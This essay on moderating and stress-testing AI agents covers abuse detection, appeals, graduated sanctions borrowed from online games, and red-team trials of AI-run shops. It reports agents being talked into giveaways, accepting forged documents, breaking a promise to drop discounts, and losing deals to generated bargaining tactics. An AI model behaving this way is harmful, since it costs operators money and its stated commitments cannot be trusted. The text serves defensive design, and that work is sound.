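Intent is hard to establish. A security researcher, a novelist and a thief might all send the same request for a convincing email in which a bank asks for a password, and the thief can claim to be either of the others. Anthropic's new rule against cruelty to its models has the same difficulty. It permits testing and frustration, so whoever applies it has to work out why a user was cruel.

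Operators can sometimes identify abuse from an agent's actions when its words are ambiguous. A novelist and a thief might both ask for a phishing email, but only the thief needs it sent. If the user asks the agent to send it to 500 of a bank's customers, the operator can stop the agent without deciding what kind of person asked. A researcher who has to send test emails can get written permission from the bank first.

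This doesn't help when the text itself is dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon. The agent can refuse such requests from everybody without accusing anyone. Refusing one request also needs much less evidence than closing an account. A flag that is right 9% of the time justifies looking more closely, but not banning someone.

### Human review and appeals

AI companies combine software with human reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might refer the case to the police. This division of work resembles the one Blackburn and Kwak proposed for the Tribunal, but the consequences for the accused can be more serious than losing a game account.

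Human review also takes some privacy from innocent users. In the example, sending every flag from the first detector to a person would expose 9,990 innocent conversations, so a second automatic check protects privacy as well as saving time. Jurors in the Tribunal saw anonymous chat from a match that nine other people had played in, but showing private conversations to volunteers would be reckless. Trained staff should review them instead, and see no more than they need.

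Anyone who loses access should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Yin and colleagues point to the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation guidelines that several organisations and academics launched in 2018. The principles call on platforms to tell people about a restriction, explain which rule they broke and how, and offer a fair appeal. An AI operator could explain the violation by showing the user the messages in question. It doesn't have to reveal the detector's threshold, and doing so would help attackers stay just below it.

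Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. These figures are useful, but they don't show how many innocent people were banned, because many never appeal. Suppose an operator banned everyone flagged by both independent checks, including about 500 innocent people. If 40% of the innocent people appealed and reviewers corrected 90% of those mistakes, 180 would get their accounts back and 320 would not. The operator can estimate how many bans were mistaken by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

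### Moderators from the community

After his experience with Ultima Online, Koster still thought its designers had given up too early on letting players govern themselves. In his essay on the neverending griefing discussion, he points to Reddit and Discord, which divide their users into small communities and give each a lot of control over its own area. He argues that this works better than moderating everything centrally, which he thinks was workable in EverQuest but failed in much larger games and on social networks.

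His argument is convincing for a group like the cycling club. Its moderators know that one member always swears and means nothing by it, and that another has been feuding with the treasurer. A distant reviewer would see only the swearing. The moderators also see every complaint about the same few hundred people, so they can notice a pattern of spiteful reports.

Readers of Koster's essay objected that local moderators abuse their position. One wrote that on Reddit people were gaming the system "AS moderators". Another cited the "iron law of oligarchy", the theory that a small group eventually comes to rule every democratic organisation. That reader thought the danger was smaller in Koster's planned game, Stars Reach, because players could easily leave a badly governed planet for another.

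The harder it is to leave a group, the more a user needs an appeal outside it. Members of a cycling club can leave, though they may lose their friends, while an employee who has to use the company's agent can't leave without finding another job. In the club, a complaint about a moderator should go to the secretary, and in a company it should go to someone outside the accused manager's team. The person who hears the complaint also needs a copy of the log that the accused can't edit.

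A community also can't judge cases when an agent's users don't form one. The customers of a shop's AI assistant, for example, don't know each other and shouldn't read each other's conversations about refunds. The shop has to judge those cases itself, which brings back the cost that Koster wanted to avoid. But a narrow agent with tight limits produces fewer disputes than a game world full of armed players. Most of its disputes are about money, and records usually make those easier to judge than disputes about insults.

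## Choosing sanctions

A shop whose records show that a customer has cheated on refunds still has to decide what to do about it. Online games have tried sanctions ranging from a polite warning to blocking a player's computer. Many start with a mild sanction and save harsher ones for players who persist. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) reports that earlier research on online communities recommended such graduated sanctions because they make penalties more effective and more legitimate.

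### From a warning to a hardware ban

A warning penalizes a player only if they offend again. Muting is more severe, and Call of Duty uses it on players whose speech breaks its rules. It may also restrict their other social features (Call of Duty, *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report*, 2024). League of Legends escalated its penalties in four steps: restricted chat for ten games, restricted chat for 25 games, a two-week suspension and a permanent ban (Kou, *Punishment and Its Discontents*, 2021).

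Muting takes away only the ability a player has abused, and the same approach could apply to other abilities. Koster spent years looking for a way to let players police a large game and didn't find one. Many months after leaving Ultima Online, he thought of punishing killers by taking away their ability to kill, and he says "I bet" player policing would have worked that way. Player police would no longer have had to catch the same killer every week, and the killer could have carried on trading or exploring. However, the killer could presumably have created a new character and killed again. Koster also warns that people with power and no accountability tend to become griefers themselves, so players could have abused the power to impose this punishment.

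Taking away one ability from an abusive player may not satisfy the victims. In 2026, League of Legends began banning players from matches for hate speech, threats and severe aggression, instead of only from chat. The chat bans may well have stopped the abuse, but according to League of Legends' */dev*, players had complained that it felt wrong to see people who "said awful things" join another match immediately.

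Other games change whom an offender plays with. Dota 2 sends players who abandon matches to a low-priority queue. Grand Theft Auto Online puts players who keep destroying other people's vehicles into "bad sport" lobbies, where they mostly meet each other. This protects other players without losing the offender as a customer. But anyone placed there by mistake has to play with much worse company than before.

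Suspensions can also be partial. In August 2023, Microsoft's gaming service, Xbox, adopted a strike system similar to penalty points on a driving licence (Xbox, 2023). Each strike stays on a player's record for six months. Two strikes lead to a one-day suspension, four to seven days, and eight to a year. Suspended players can't use messages, voice chat or multiplayer games, but they can still play alone and keep everything they bought. Xbox reserves the right to close an account for the most serious violations.

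A hardware ban blocks every account on a particular computer or console. To return, a banned player needs new equipment, not just a new account, unless they can disguise the old equipment. The ban can also punish a sibling who shares the device or a stranger who buys it second-hand.

Granneman's *Laws & enforcement in virtual worlds* quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who calls banishment the worst punishment available because anyone who finds a lesser one too burdensome can quit. No milder sanction can therefore burden a player more than losing the account would. Koster is even more pessimistic in *Enforcing social mores online, or policing the virtual world*. He writes that virtual worlds have no real penalties, "only increasing obstacles", but adds that few people are determined enough to get past them all.

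### What the companies report

Game companies publish encouraging figures on repeat offending. Riot's older figures appear in Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* (2016). Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System* (2025) reproduces a post by Riot designer Matt Leung-Harrison that gives a newer one. Microsoft's figures come from its 2023 announcement and from Xbox (2024), and the Call of Duty figure comes from the game's second progress report, published in October 2024.

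| Company | Sanction | Share who offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Riot, by 2016 | Ban, telling the player only the type of offence | 50% within three months |
| Riot, by 2016 | Ban, showing the player the messages and the jurors' verdict | 30% |
| Riot, by 2016 | Automated penalty, with feedback within 5–10 minutes | 8% |
| Xbox, 2022 | Temporary suspension | About 33% |
| Xbox, from August 2023 | Strike | 12% |
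| Call of Duty, 2024 | Penalty for voice chat | 20% |
| Riot, 2025 | Penalties in general | Under 10% |

Riot's early figures suggest that penalties work better when they are quick and specific. Before Riot sent explanations, many banned players didn't know what they had done wrong. But the automated system may have punished milder offenders than the jurors did, and those players would have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

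The fall in Xbox's rate from 33% to 12% is also hard to interpret, because Xbox published the second figure nine months after it introduced strikes, when some players had had little time to get another. The wording of the Call of Duty figure could mean that 20% offended again at any time since the game's launch or only during July. Call of Duty also reported 67% fewer repeat offenders after it improved enforcement in June 2024. If fewer people were playing by then, part of that fall would have happened anyway.

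None of these reoffending figures is compared with the rate among similar offenders who went unpunished. This matters because Leung-Harrison says that 95% of disruptive incidents come from players who usually behave well. Suppose such a player lashes out in 1% of matches, to use his example, and Riot catches half of these outbursts. Even if the first penalty changed nothing, the player would have only about a 10% chance of a second one over the next 20 matches. A reoffending rate below 10% therefore doesn't show how well penalties work.

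A company could test whether a penalty prevents repeat offences by punishing a randomly chosen half of a group of minor offenders. If 12% of the punished players and 15% of the others offended again, the penalty would have stopped three in every hundred punished players from reoffending. The company would need about 2,000 players in each half for a good chance of detecting a difference that small. If leaving offenders unpunished seemed unfair to their victims, it could compare short suspensions with long ones.

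Riot has run experiments with a comparison group, but they tested messages shown to players in general, not penalties. The messages varied in wording, colour and timing, for a total of 216 combinations. A warning that teammates perform worse after harassment reduced offensive language by 11% and verbal abuse by 6.2%, but only when it appeared in red. Even if none of the combinations had any effect, about 11 would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Riot has released only a few of the results.

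Leung-Harrison also says that harsher penalties did not meaningfully change how often League players offended, but gives no numbers. Riot has since become stricter. Smith (2026), in *Riot is quietly rewriting how League handles trolls*, reports a tenfold increase in daily bans for griefing and deliberately losing, and a claim that the detection system is 99.95% accurate. That figure means little without knowing how many players are guilty, because if one in 2,000 were, a system that flagged nobody would also be 99.95% accurate. The bans can be worthwhile even if they deter nobody, because they remove offenders from other people's matches.

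Academic researchers found somewhat less encouraging results in Call of Duty's records. Activision sponsored their study, *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (2024), and employed some of the researchers. Between 16% and 18% of players punished for offensive chat or names were punished again for the same reason within about a month. Moderators reviewed only about 14% of reports, so the true share who offended again was probably higher. Only 0.25% of punished cheaters were caught cheating again, but some may have moved to another account or hidden their cheating better.

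### Studies of bans and warnings

The most convincing evidence comes from Facebook comments, but it isn't independent because one of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) examines a system in which software scored comments and deleted those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are almost identical, so people whose comments scored just below it make a good comparison group. First-time offenders whose comments were deleted also received a warning.

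In the next seven days, people just below the threshold wrote 13 comments on average and had 0.23 further interventions against them. Deletion reduced comments by 4.6 and interventions by 0.12. Interventions fell by about half, partly because people wrote less, and by roughly a quarter per comment. A mild sanction can evidently change behaviour, at least for a week. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no clear effect.

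Longer penalties may do little to prevent reoffending. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) finds that the length of a temporary block on Wikipedia doesn't appear to affect whether the person reoffends. People whose blocks were later shortened by a moderator were much less likely to reoffend. The researchers suggest that a shortened block seems fairer. Moderators may also shorten blocks mainly for people who apologise sincerely, who may be less likely to reoffend anyway.

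Another finding about Wikipedia shows why a comparison group matters. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) reports that earlier researchers found violations were more likely after a block, but did not claim that the block caused the increase. A bitter dispute might lead someone to break the rules both before and after a block.

Some offenders respond to a sanction by leaving. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that after Reddit closed many communities at once, 15.6% of the affected users posted nothing for seven months. In 14 of the 15 communities studied, the users who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, and those who stayed became less toxic on average. Reddit benefited, but the people who left may have moved to other sites or come back under new names.

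Kou's study helps explain why a permanent ban may not reform anybody. He and his colleagues analysed 197 discussions of League's bans, with 7,142 comments. Some players thought bans purified the community by removing people who were beyond reform. Others pointed out that Riot bans only the account, and its owner can buy another cheaply. One player described losing to a far more skilled opponent who said he was on a spare account only because Riot had banned his main one. Some expected banned players to behave worse on an account they cared less about. The comments don't measure how often this happens, but the problem is plausible. Leung-Harrison acknowledges that banned players sometimes return on new accounts or ones borrowed from inactive friends.

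### The same steps for an agent

An operator has a similar range of sanctions. The entries below are judgements, since hardly anyone has measured how sanctions affect an agent's users.

| Step | Whom it deters | Whom it moves elsewhere | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the request | People who asked out of curiosity | People who will rephrase, or ask another company's agent | An answer they needed |
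| Give a dull reply | People who want a funny clip | People who want an audience, to a livelier chatbot | A curt answer |
| Slow down | Programs that need many attempts | Attackers with many accounts | Waiting |
| Withdraw one tool | People who abuse that tool | People who can do the same harm with another tool or account | Extra work for one kind of task |
| End the conversation | People who rely on wearing the agent down | Anyone persistent, to a new conversation | Explaining the task again |
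| Suspend the account | People whose files and history are in it | People with throwaway accounts | Lost access, perhaps just before a deadline |
| Go to law | People with a known name and something to lose | Attackers whom nobody can identify or reach | Legal fees and months of worry |

An agent can decline a request without deciding that the user has done something wrong, because declining is more a limit on what the agent does than a punishment. A dull reply can be just as harmless, as long as it is true. If somebody keeps trying to make a shop's agent swear, the agent can repeat one plain sentence about what it can help with.

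Slowing an account's messages works mainly against programs. At one message every two minutes, 10,000 attempts from one account would take nearly 14 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could still finish in under three and a half hours, so the operator also needs a combined limit on all new accounts.

Koster's idea of removing one ability carries over to AI agents better than any other game sanction. An agent's tools are separate programs, so the operator can stop the agent from issuing refunds to a user and still let it answer that user's questions about deliveries. A user who loses only one tool also has less reason to open a new account. But the operator has to withdraw every tool the user could use to do the same harm. Someone who has used the agent to harass strangers by email shouldn't be able to continue through calendar invitations.

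Putting offenders in a separate pool makes little sense for private conversations, where users are already separated from each other. In a group, the operator can let an offender use the agent privately but not in the shared channel. Hardware bans also work poorly for agents used in a browser, because a web page can't examine a computer as thoroughly as an installed game can.

### Agents that end conversations

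In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end some conversations in its consumer chat service. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the models should do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. They should not end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

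Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations mainly for the models' sake. It is highly uncertain whether they have any moral status, but Anthropic had seen apparent distress when users persistently sought harmful content, and considered the feature a precaution with little downside. It did not design the feature as a punishment. The user can start another conversation at once, or edit an earlier message in the old one and continue from there. When a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, Claude "just kept chatting" (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

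An operator that wants to stop attacks would have to design the feature differently, so that the attacker must start again with an empty conversation. Ending a long conversation is useful when an attacker has gradually worn down the agent's resistance, because a new one starts without the earlier persuasion. If the attacker can edit the last message before the refusal, they keep that persuasion and can try one new ending after another.

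The software should also finish or cancel pending actions before it closes anything, or an innocent customer may not know whether a refund went through. In a group chat, it should shut out only the person responsible. If the agent left the whole group, a griefer could spoil the chat for everyone by provoking it, as players could with Darth Vader in Fortnite.

### Millions of closed accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, earlier edition). It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025).

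The number of abusive people almost certainly did not rise eightfold in six months. Anthropic's help page says it bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms, or being created in countries it doesn't serve. Its totals combine all of these. The count also depends on how early a company catches fake accounts. Xbox's enforcement actions against fake accounts fell from 16.3 million to 7.3 million between two reports, which Xbox attributes to blocking more of them at creation.

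Mistakes are common enough that every sanction should be reversible where possible. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024. The totals don't show whether its bans had become less accurate or its reviewers more generous. Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026) reports that Xbox players made 332,000 appeals in 2025 and that 26% of them, or about 86,000, succeeded.

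A mistaken ban can harm an AI user more than a game player, particularly if the agent holds years of work. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to appeal, export their data or delete their account. Other operators should do the same. An export may let a wrongly banned student recover their thesis, and a thief gains nothing from a copy of their own old conversations.

### Secret sanctions

The sanctions above are visible to the person who receives them. An operator could instead give suspected attackers worse answers without telling them. This would deny attackers the feedback they get from refusals, which they can use to reword a request until the refusals stop. If every attempt gets a plausible answer, they have to test each answer to see whether it is any good.

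Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026 with a model called Claude Fable 5. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the system silently passed requests about developing advanced AI to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, but users couldn't tell when it happened to them. Researchers found the passage and protested, and the day after the release Anthropic promised to make each switch visible and to give a reason to developers whose software uses the model. The company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," but kept the restriction.

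This was a safeguard for a type of request rather than a penalty for bad behaviour, but a secret sanction has the same faults. The operator deceives its users, and people who are wrongly flagged can't appeal because they don't know they have been sanctioned. They may also rely on the bad answers, so a programmer might install faulty code or a patient might take the wrong dose of a medicine. When abuse is rare, mistaken flags can easily outnumber correct ones, and most of the people who get bad answers will then be innocent.

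The attacker is also better placed to notice the trick. They can ask the same question from a second account, or ask something they already know the answer to. Honest users, who were never the target, have no reason to check, so the trick may fool them for longer.

A general notice doesn't solve this, because it doesn't tell users when an output has been modified. Under Anthropic's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, the company may "block or modify model outputs when inputs violate our Usage Policy". Games also hide some penalties. Counter-Strike's hidden trust score, for example, can leave a player with worse teammates, but it doesn't give the player false information.

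An operator can tell a user about a sanction without revealing how it detected the abuse. For example, it can say "we have turned off refunds on this account" but not disclose which pattern it detected. If it is investigating a suspicious payment, it can hold the payment for two days and truthfully describe it as "under review". The operator should never knowingly give a user a wrong or weakened answer and present it as its best.

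### A ladder for a public chat agent

The imaginary shop's agent answers anyone's questions and gives small refunds to signed-in customers. The thresholds below are starting points that the shop should adjust. A violation is "confirmed" once an employee has checked it against the payment and delivery records.

| Step | Threshold | What happens | When it expires | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decline | One forbidden request | A short, plain refusal | At once | Rephrase, or use a link to staff |
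| 2. Slow down | Five refusals in ten minutes | One message a minute | After an hour | The link to staff, which has no delay |
| 3. End the conversation | Ten refusals in one conversation | The next conversation starts empty | At once | The link to staff |
| 4. Withdraw refunds | One confirmed false claim | Staff handle this customer's refunds | After 90 days | A second employee replies within two working days |
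| 5. Suspend | A second confirmed violation within six months | No agent, though staff still answer email | After seven days | A second employee replies within one working day |
| 6. Close the account | A third within six months, or one confirmed theft from another customer | No new orders or conversations | The customer can reapply after a year | A manager new to the case replies within five working days |
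| 7. Go to law | A confirmed fraud above $5,000, or a credible threat to a person | A police report or a claim in court | The authorities or the court decide | Through the courts |

The software can apply the first three steps on its own because they delay an innocent customer by a few minutes at most. It keeps no lasting record of them, so a novelist whose requests are repeatedly refused gets no closer to a ban. From step 4 on, an employee has to confirm the violation, and the shop has to tell the customer what it found. The message should identify the order and the evidence, since the results from Riot suggest that people learn little from a vague accusation.

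Suppose an employee confirms on 3 March that a customer claimed a refund for a coat and kept it. Staff handle the customer's refunds until 1 June. If the shop confirms another violation on 20 May, it suspends the customer's use of the agent until 27 May. If the customer commits no other violation until 3 September, the first one expires and the shop starts again at step 4 for any later violation.

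Suppose the courier then finds the coat in its warehouse. The customer was telling the truth, so the shop deletes the March violation. It should also recalculate any later sanctions, because the May violation is now the first and shouldn't have led to a suspension. Xbox similarly removes a strike when it reverses a penalty.

A patient cheat could learn the timetable and make one false claim every six months. With the existing cap of $100 per customer in 30 days, the cheat would gain about $200 a year if the shop caught each claim. The shop can probably accept that loss, and a record that never expired would punish honest people for old mistakes. A cheat could also file many appeals, so the shop allows one appeal per sanction, and a second only if there is new evidence.

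The ladder is weakest against people who haven't signed in. The shop can apply only the first three steps to them, and they can escape the second and third by opening a new browser window. The shop should therefore give them an agent that can explain the opening hours and returns policy but has no access to orders or money.

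## Testing with hostile users and correcting after launch

The shop's refund limits and sanctions will work only if its designers have guessed what attackers will try. Designers tend to guess badly because they know what each feature is for and mostly picture tricks that would fool a person. At KA-Worlds, for example, a teenager got around the safe words within minutes. Several companies have let people attack AI shopkeepers, then repaired the agents and tried again, so these trials show fairly well what such testing can find.

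### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

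The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at resisting ordinary haggling. People talked it into issuing discount codes, and it then reduced other customers' prices because of those codes. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, a heavy metal item that had become an office joke. It also bought many more cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. None of this required a jailbreak, because shops are allowed to give discounts.

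One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but offered them again within days. Operators therefore shouldn't treat an agent's promise to change its behavior as a fix.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with better tools. Claudius could now always see what an item had cost and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. This raised its prices and lengthened its delivery estimates, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this phase, ranks such procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now rarely lost money over a week.

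Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop revenue. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor second check.

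The better results don't show how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. The attacks also changed as employees began to tire of asking for discounts and tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the manager's name, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive.

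By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in several companies' offices, with more than 500 users. People at every site usually tried to fool the agents several times a day, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent held a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. After somebody questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. Human reviewers also stopped an email that an agent had mistakenly written to MIT, asking about licensing algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have $1 million.

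### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Once attacks by its own staff slowed, Anthropic looked for new testers. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) reports that Anthropic lent a machine to the columnist Joanna Stern and her colleagues at The Wall Street Journal. They tried the setups from both phases.

The journalists told the vending machine agent they needed a PlayStation "for marketing purposes", asked for free snacks for a company event and produced fake official documents (Huang, Payne and colleagues, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*). The agent bought the PlayStation and some live fish, and at one point offered everything in the machine for free. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, the team in charge ended the trial after three weeks. By then the journalists had talked the agent into giving away its whole stock,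 and it had lost hundreds of dollars (Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to the earlier coverage).

This inexpensive test showed that profits in Anthropic's own offices were a poor guide to how the agent would do elsewhere. Journalists are practised at getting people to tell them things, and these had no stake in the shop's success. A shop open to the public would get customers like them even without inviting them.

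### Shopkeepers in 2026

Before a conference that Fortune held at the start of June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a letter from the hotel that one editor had forged with Claude and that named senior Fortune staff. The Wall Street Journal's agent had accepted fake documents the year before. This suggests progress, although the task was different and one failed forgery is weak evidence.

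Vendo handled the number of requests less well. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said that an agent asked to do a hundred things in parallel "gets a bit overwhelmed". A griefer could cause this deliberately by sending many requests, even without lying in any of them.

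Andon Labs also opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September. The main problem was a lack of customers, and sales brought in far less than the model cost to run, according to the SFGATE report that Slashdot quotes. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written. An agent that can forget its own lateness policy can presumably forget a refund policy too, so the operator should keep such rules in software that checks them every time.

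### Thirty thousand ways to haggle

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published a way to find attacks that designers wouldn't think of. They gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes, and had it turn each article into about 12 bargaining strategies, for a total of roughly 30,000. Some strategies involved citing invented treaties or natural disasters. Others involved claiming that the buyer's payment software could not go above a certain price, or treating the sale as a hostage negotiation.

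The researchers tested the strategies in a simulated market with one buyer and one seller, both AI agents. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4. The buyer, which was always GPT-5, had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 benefited both. The agents had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away, and the researchers counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than $4 a bean.

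When GPT-5 played both sides without a special strategy, none of 1,000 negotiations ended in a loss. With the strategies, every seller sometimes lost.

| Seller | Share of negotiations that ended in a loss | Expected losing deals in 10,000 hostile negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 17.1% | 1,710 |

The difference for GPT-5 is unlikely to be luck. If it had lost 0.5% of the time without the strategies, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 negotiations would have been less than 1%.

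The researchers suspect that training is the cause. Models learn from text about the tricks that work on people. People then judge which of the models' responses are safe, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. Arguments too silly to fool a person rarely come up at any of these stages, so the model hasn't learned how to respond to them and tries to be helpful.

This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers say the sellers resisted familiar tactics such as appeals to authority, but give no loss rate for those tactics to compare with the rate for the odd ones. The categories also overlap, since an invented treaty is an appeal to authority. The evidence is stronger that outside material made the tests more varied, because when the researchers asked models for hostile tactics without giving them an article, they got the standard ones from the negotiation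 literature.

Newer models have come out since those in the table, and Huang and colleagues promised a further study on whether agents can resist such strategies. An operator should therefore use the same method to measure its own agent's rate.

The figure of 50 losing deals also assumes that attackers pick strategies at random. Real attackers would repeat whatever worked and tell others. If one strategy succeeded a fifth of the time and everyone used it, 10,000 negotiations would produce 2,000 losing deals. A test report should therefore give the best attack's success rate as well as the average across all attacks.

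### What a price floor stops

If each of the 50 losing deals sells ten beans at $2.50 each, the seller loses $15 per deal, or $750 in total. If the payment software rejects any price below $4, the loss falls to zero, no matter what argument persuaded the agent.

The floor doesn't protect the seller's profit. If honest customers pay $6 a bean and 1,000 hostile ones each talk the agent down to the $4 floor for five beans, the seller earns $10,000 less than it would have at $6. A higher floor reduces this loss, and fixed prices prevent it but also rule out useful haggling.

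Many of the shopkeepers' mistakes had little to do with item prices. The last column of the table lists suggestions.

| Mistake | Would a price floor stop it? | Limit to add |
|---|---|---|
| Selling metal cubes below cost | Yes, if the software knows the cost | Take the cost from the supplier's invoice, never from the conversation |
| Giving stock away | Yes, if a gift counts as a sale at $0 | Allow a few dollars' worth of gifts a day |
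| Selling $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Only if credit counts as goods | Sell credit at face value |
| Replacing discounts with refunds | No | Cap refunds |
| Buying a PlayStation | No, because the money goes when the agent buys it | Require approval for anything outside the usual stock |
| Agreeing to an illegal contract | No | Let the agent make only ordinary sales |
| Recording orders it hasn't placed | No | Take the status from the supplier's confirmation |

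The software should also apply the floor to the whole order, after every discount, credit and free gift. Otherwise a customer could buy one item at full price and persuade the agent to add nine more for nothing.

### Recruiting and rewarding testers

Employees are the easiest testers to find, and they know the system, but those at Anthropic lost interest after some months. The imaginary shop should first recruit the staff who handle returns, because they already know how customers cheat. It should then add outsiders who persuade people for a living, such as salespeople, and a few who enjoy breaking things.

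Testers may look for something funny if they aren't given a goal. Fortune's staff asked for insects and guns, but a thief would ask politely for an ordinary refund. The shop should give some testers a dull goal, such as getting $50 they aren't owed without anyone noticing. Others can try to find a made-up customer's address or spoil the service for everyone else. Several testers should also attack at once, since Vendo had trouble handling many simultaneous requests.

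A program can add attacks that none of these people would think of by drawing strategies from encyclopedia articles on subjects unrelated to shops. Ten strategies from each of 100 articles would give the shop 1,000 attempts to run overnight, and staff would need to read only the ones that worked.

Early tests should run on a copy of the system with fake customers and payments. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius had an email tool that couldn't send real emails. Such precautions make a test less realistic, and Andon Labs acknowledges that inviting people to attack does too. The company thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile for now, but may reconsider if models start to detect that their situation is unusual.

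Rewards affect what testers look for. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* describes a contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, that aimed to find major flaws in a language model instead of one-off jailbreaks. The shop should pay for new methods that others can repeat, not for rewordings of old ones, and base the payment on what it could lose if many people used the method. It should also pay testers who find honest requests that the agent wrongly refuses. If it rewards only successful attacks, the easiest way to address their findings is to make the agent refuse nearly everything.

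Testers should also record every failed attempt, which *Agents of Chaos* didn't do, so that the shop can work out how often each attack succeeds.

### Measuring the results

The average loss per attack is the total loss divided by the number of attempts, including failed ones. If five of 1,000 attempts succeed and cost $40 each, the average is 20 cents. The shop should also report the largest single loss, since the average can be low even when one attack is very costly. It should count disclosed addresses and similar harms separately, because they can't sensibly be given a dollar value and compared with stolen goods.

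The share of honest requests refused matters just as much. Suppose the shop's agent gets 100 attacks and 10,000 honest requests a month, and a repair cuts the average loss per attack from $10 to $2. The repair saves $800 a month. But if it also raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 3%, the agent refuses 200 more honest requests. At $5 of lost profit each, those refusals cost $1,000, so the repair leaves the shop $200 a month worse off.

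The shop should measure time to repair from the first successful attack, even if nobody noticed it until later. An attacker who takes $50 every ten minutes gets $1,800 in six hours. If staff were unaware of the attack for five of those hours and spent one fixing it, detecting it sooner would save far more money than fixing it faster.

A test in which every attack fails can also be too reassuring. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

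### Widening access in stages

A gradual release limits the damage from attacks that the tests missed. The shop could release its refund tool in these stages and adjust the thresholds as it learns.

| Stage | Who can use it | Limit on refunds | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testers, on a copy of the system | Pretend money | 3,000 attacks produce no forbidden payment, and the agent refuses under 2% of honest requests |
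| 2 | 100 invited customers | $10 each, $100 a day in total | Staff have read every conversation for two weeks and found no serious fault |
| 3 | 5% of existing customers | $50 each, $250 a day in total | A month passes with losses below the staff time saved |
| 4 | All signed-in customers | $50 each, $5,000 a day in total | Testing continues every month |

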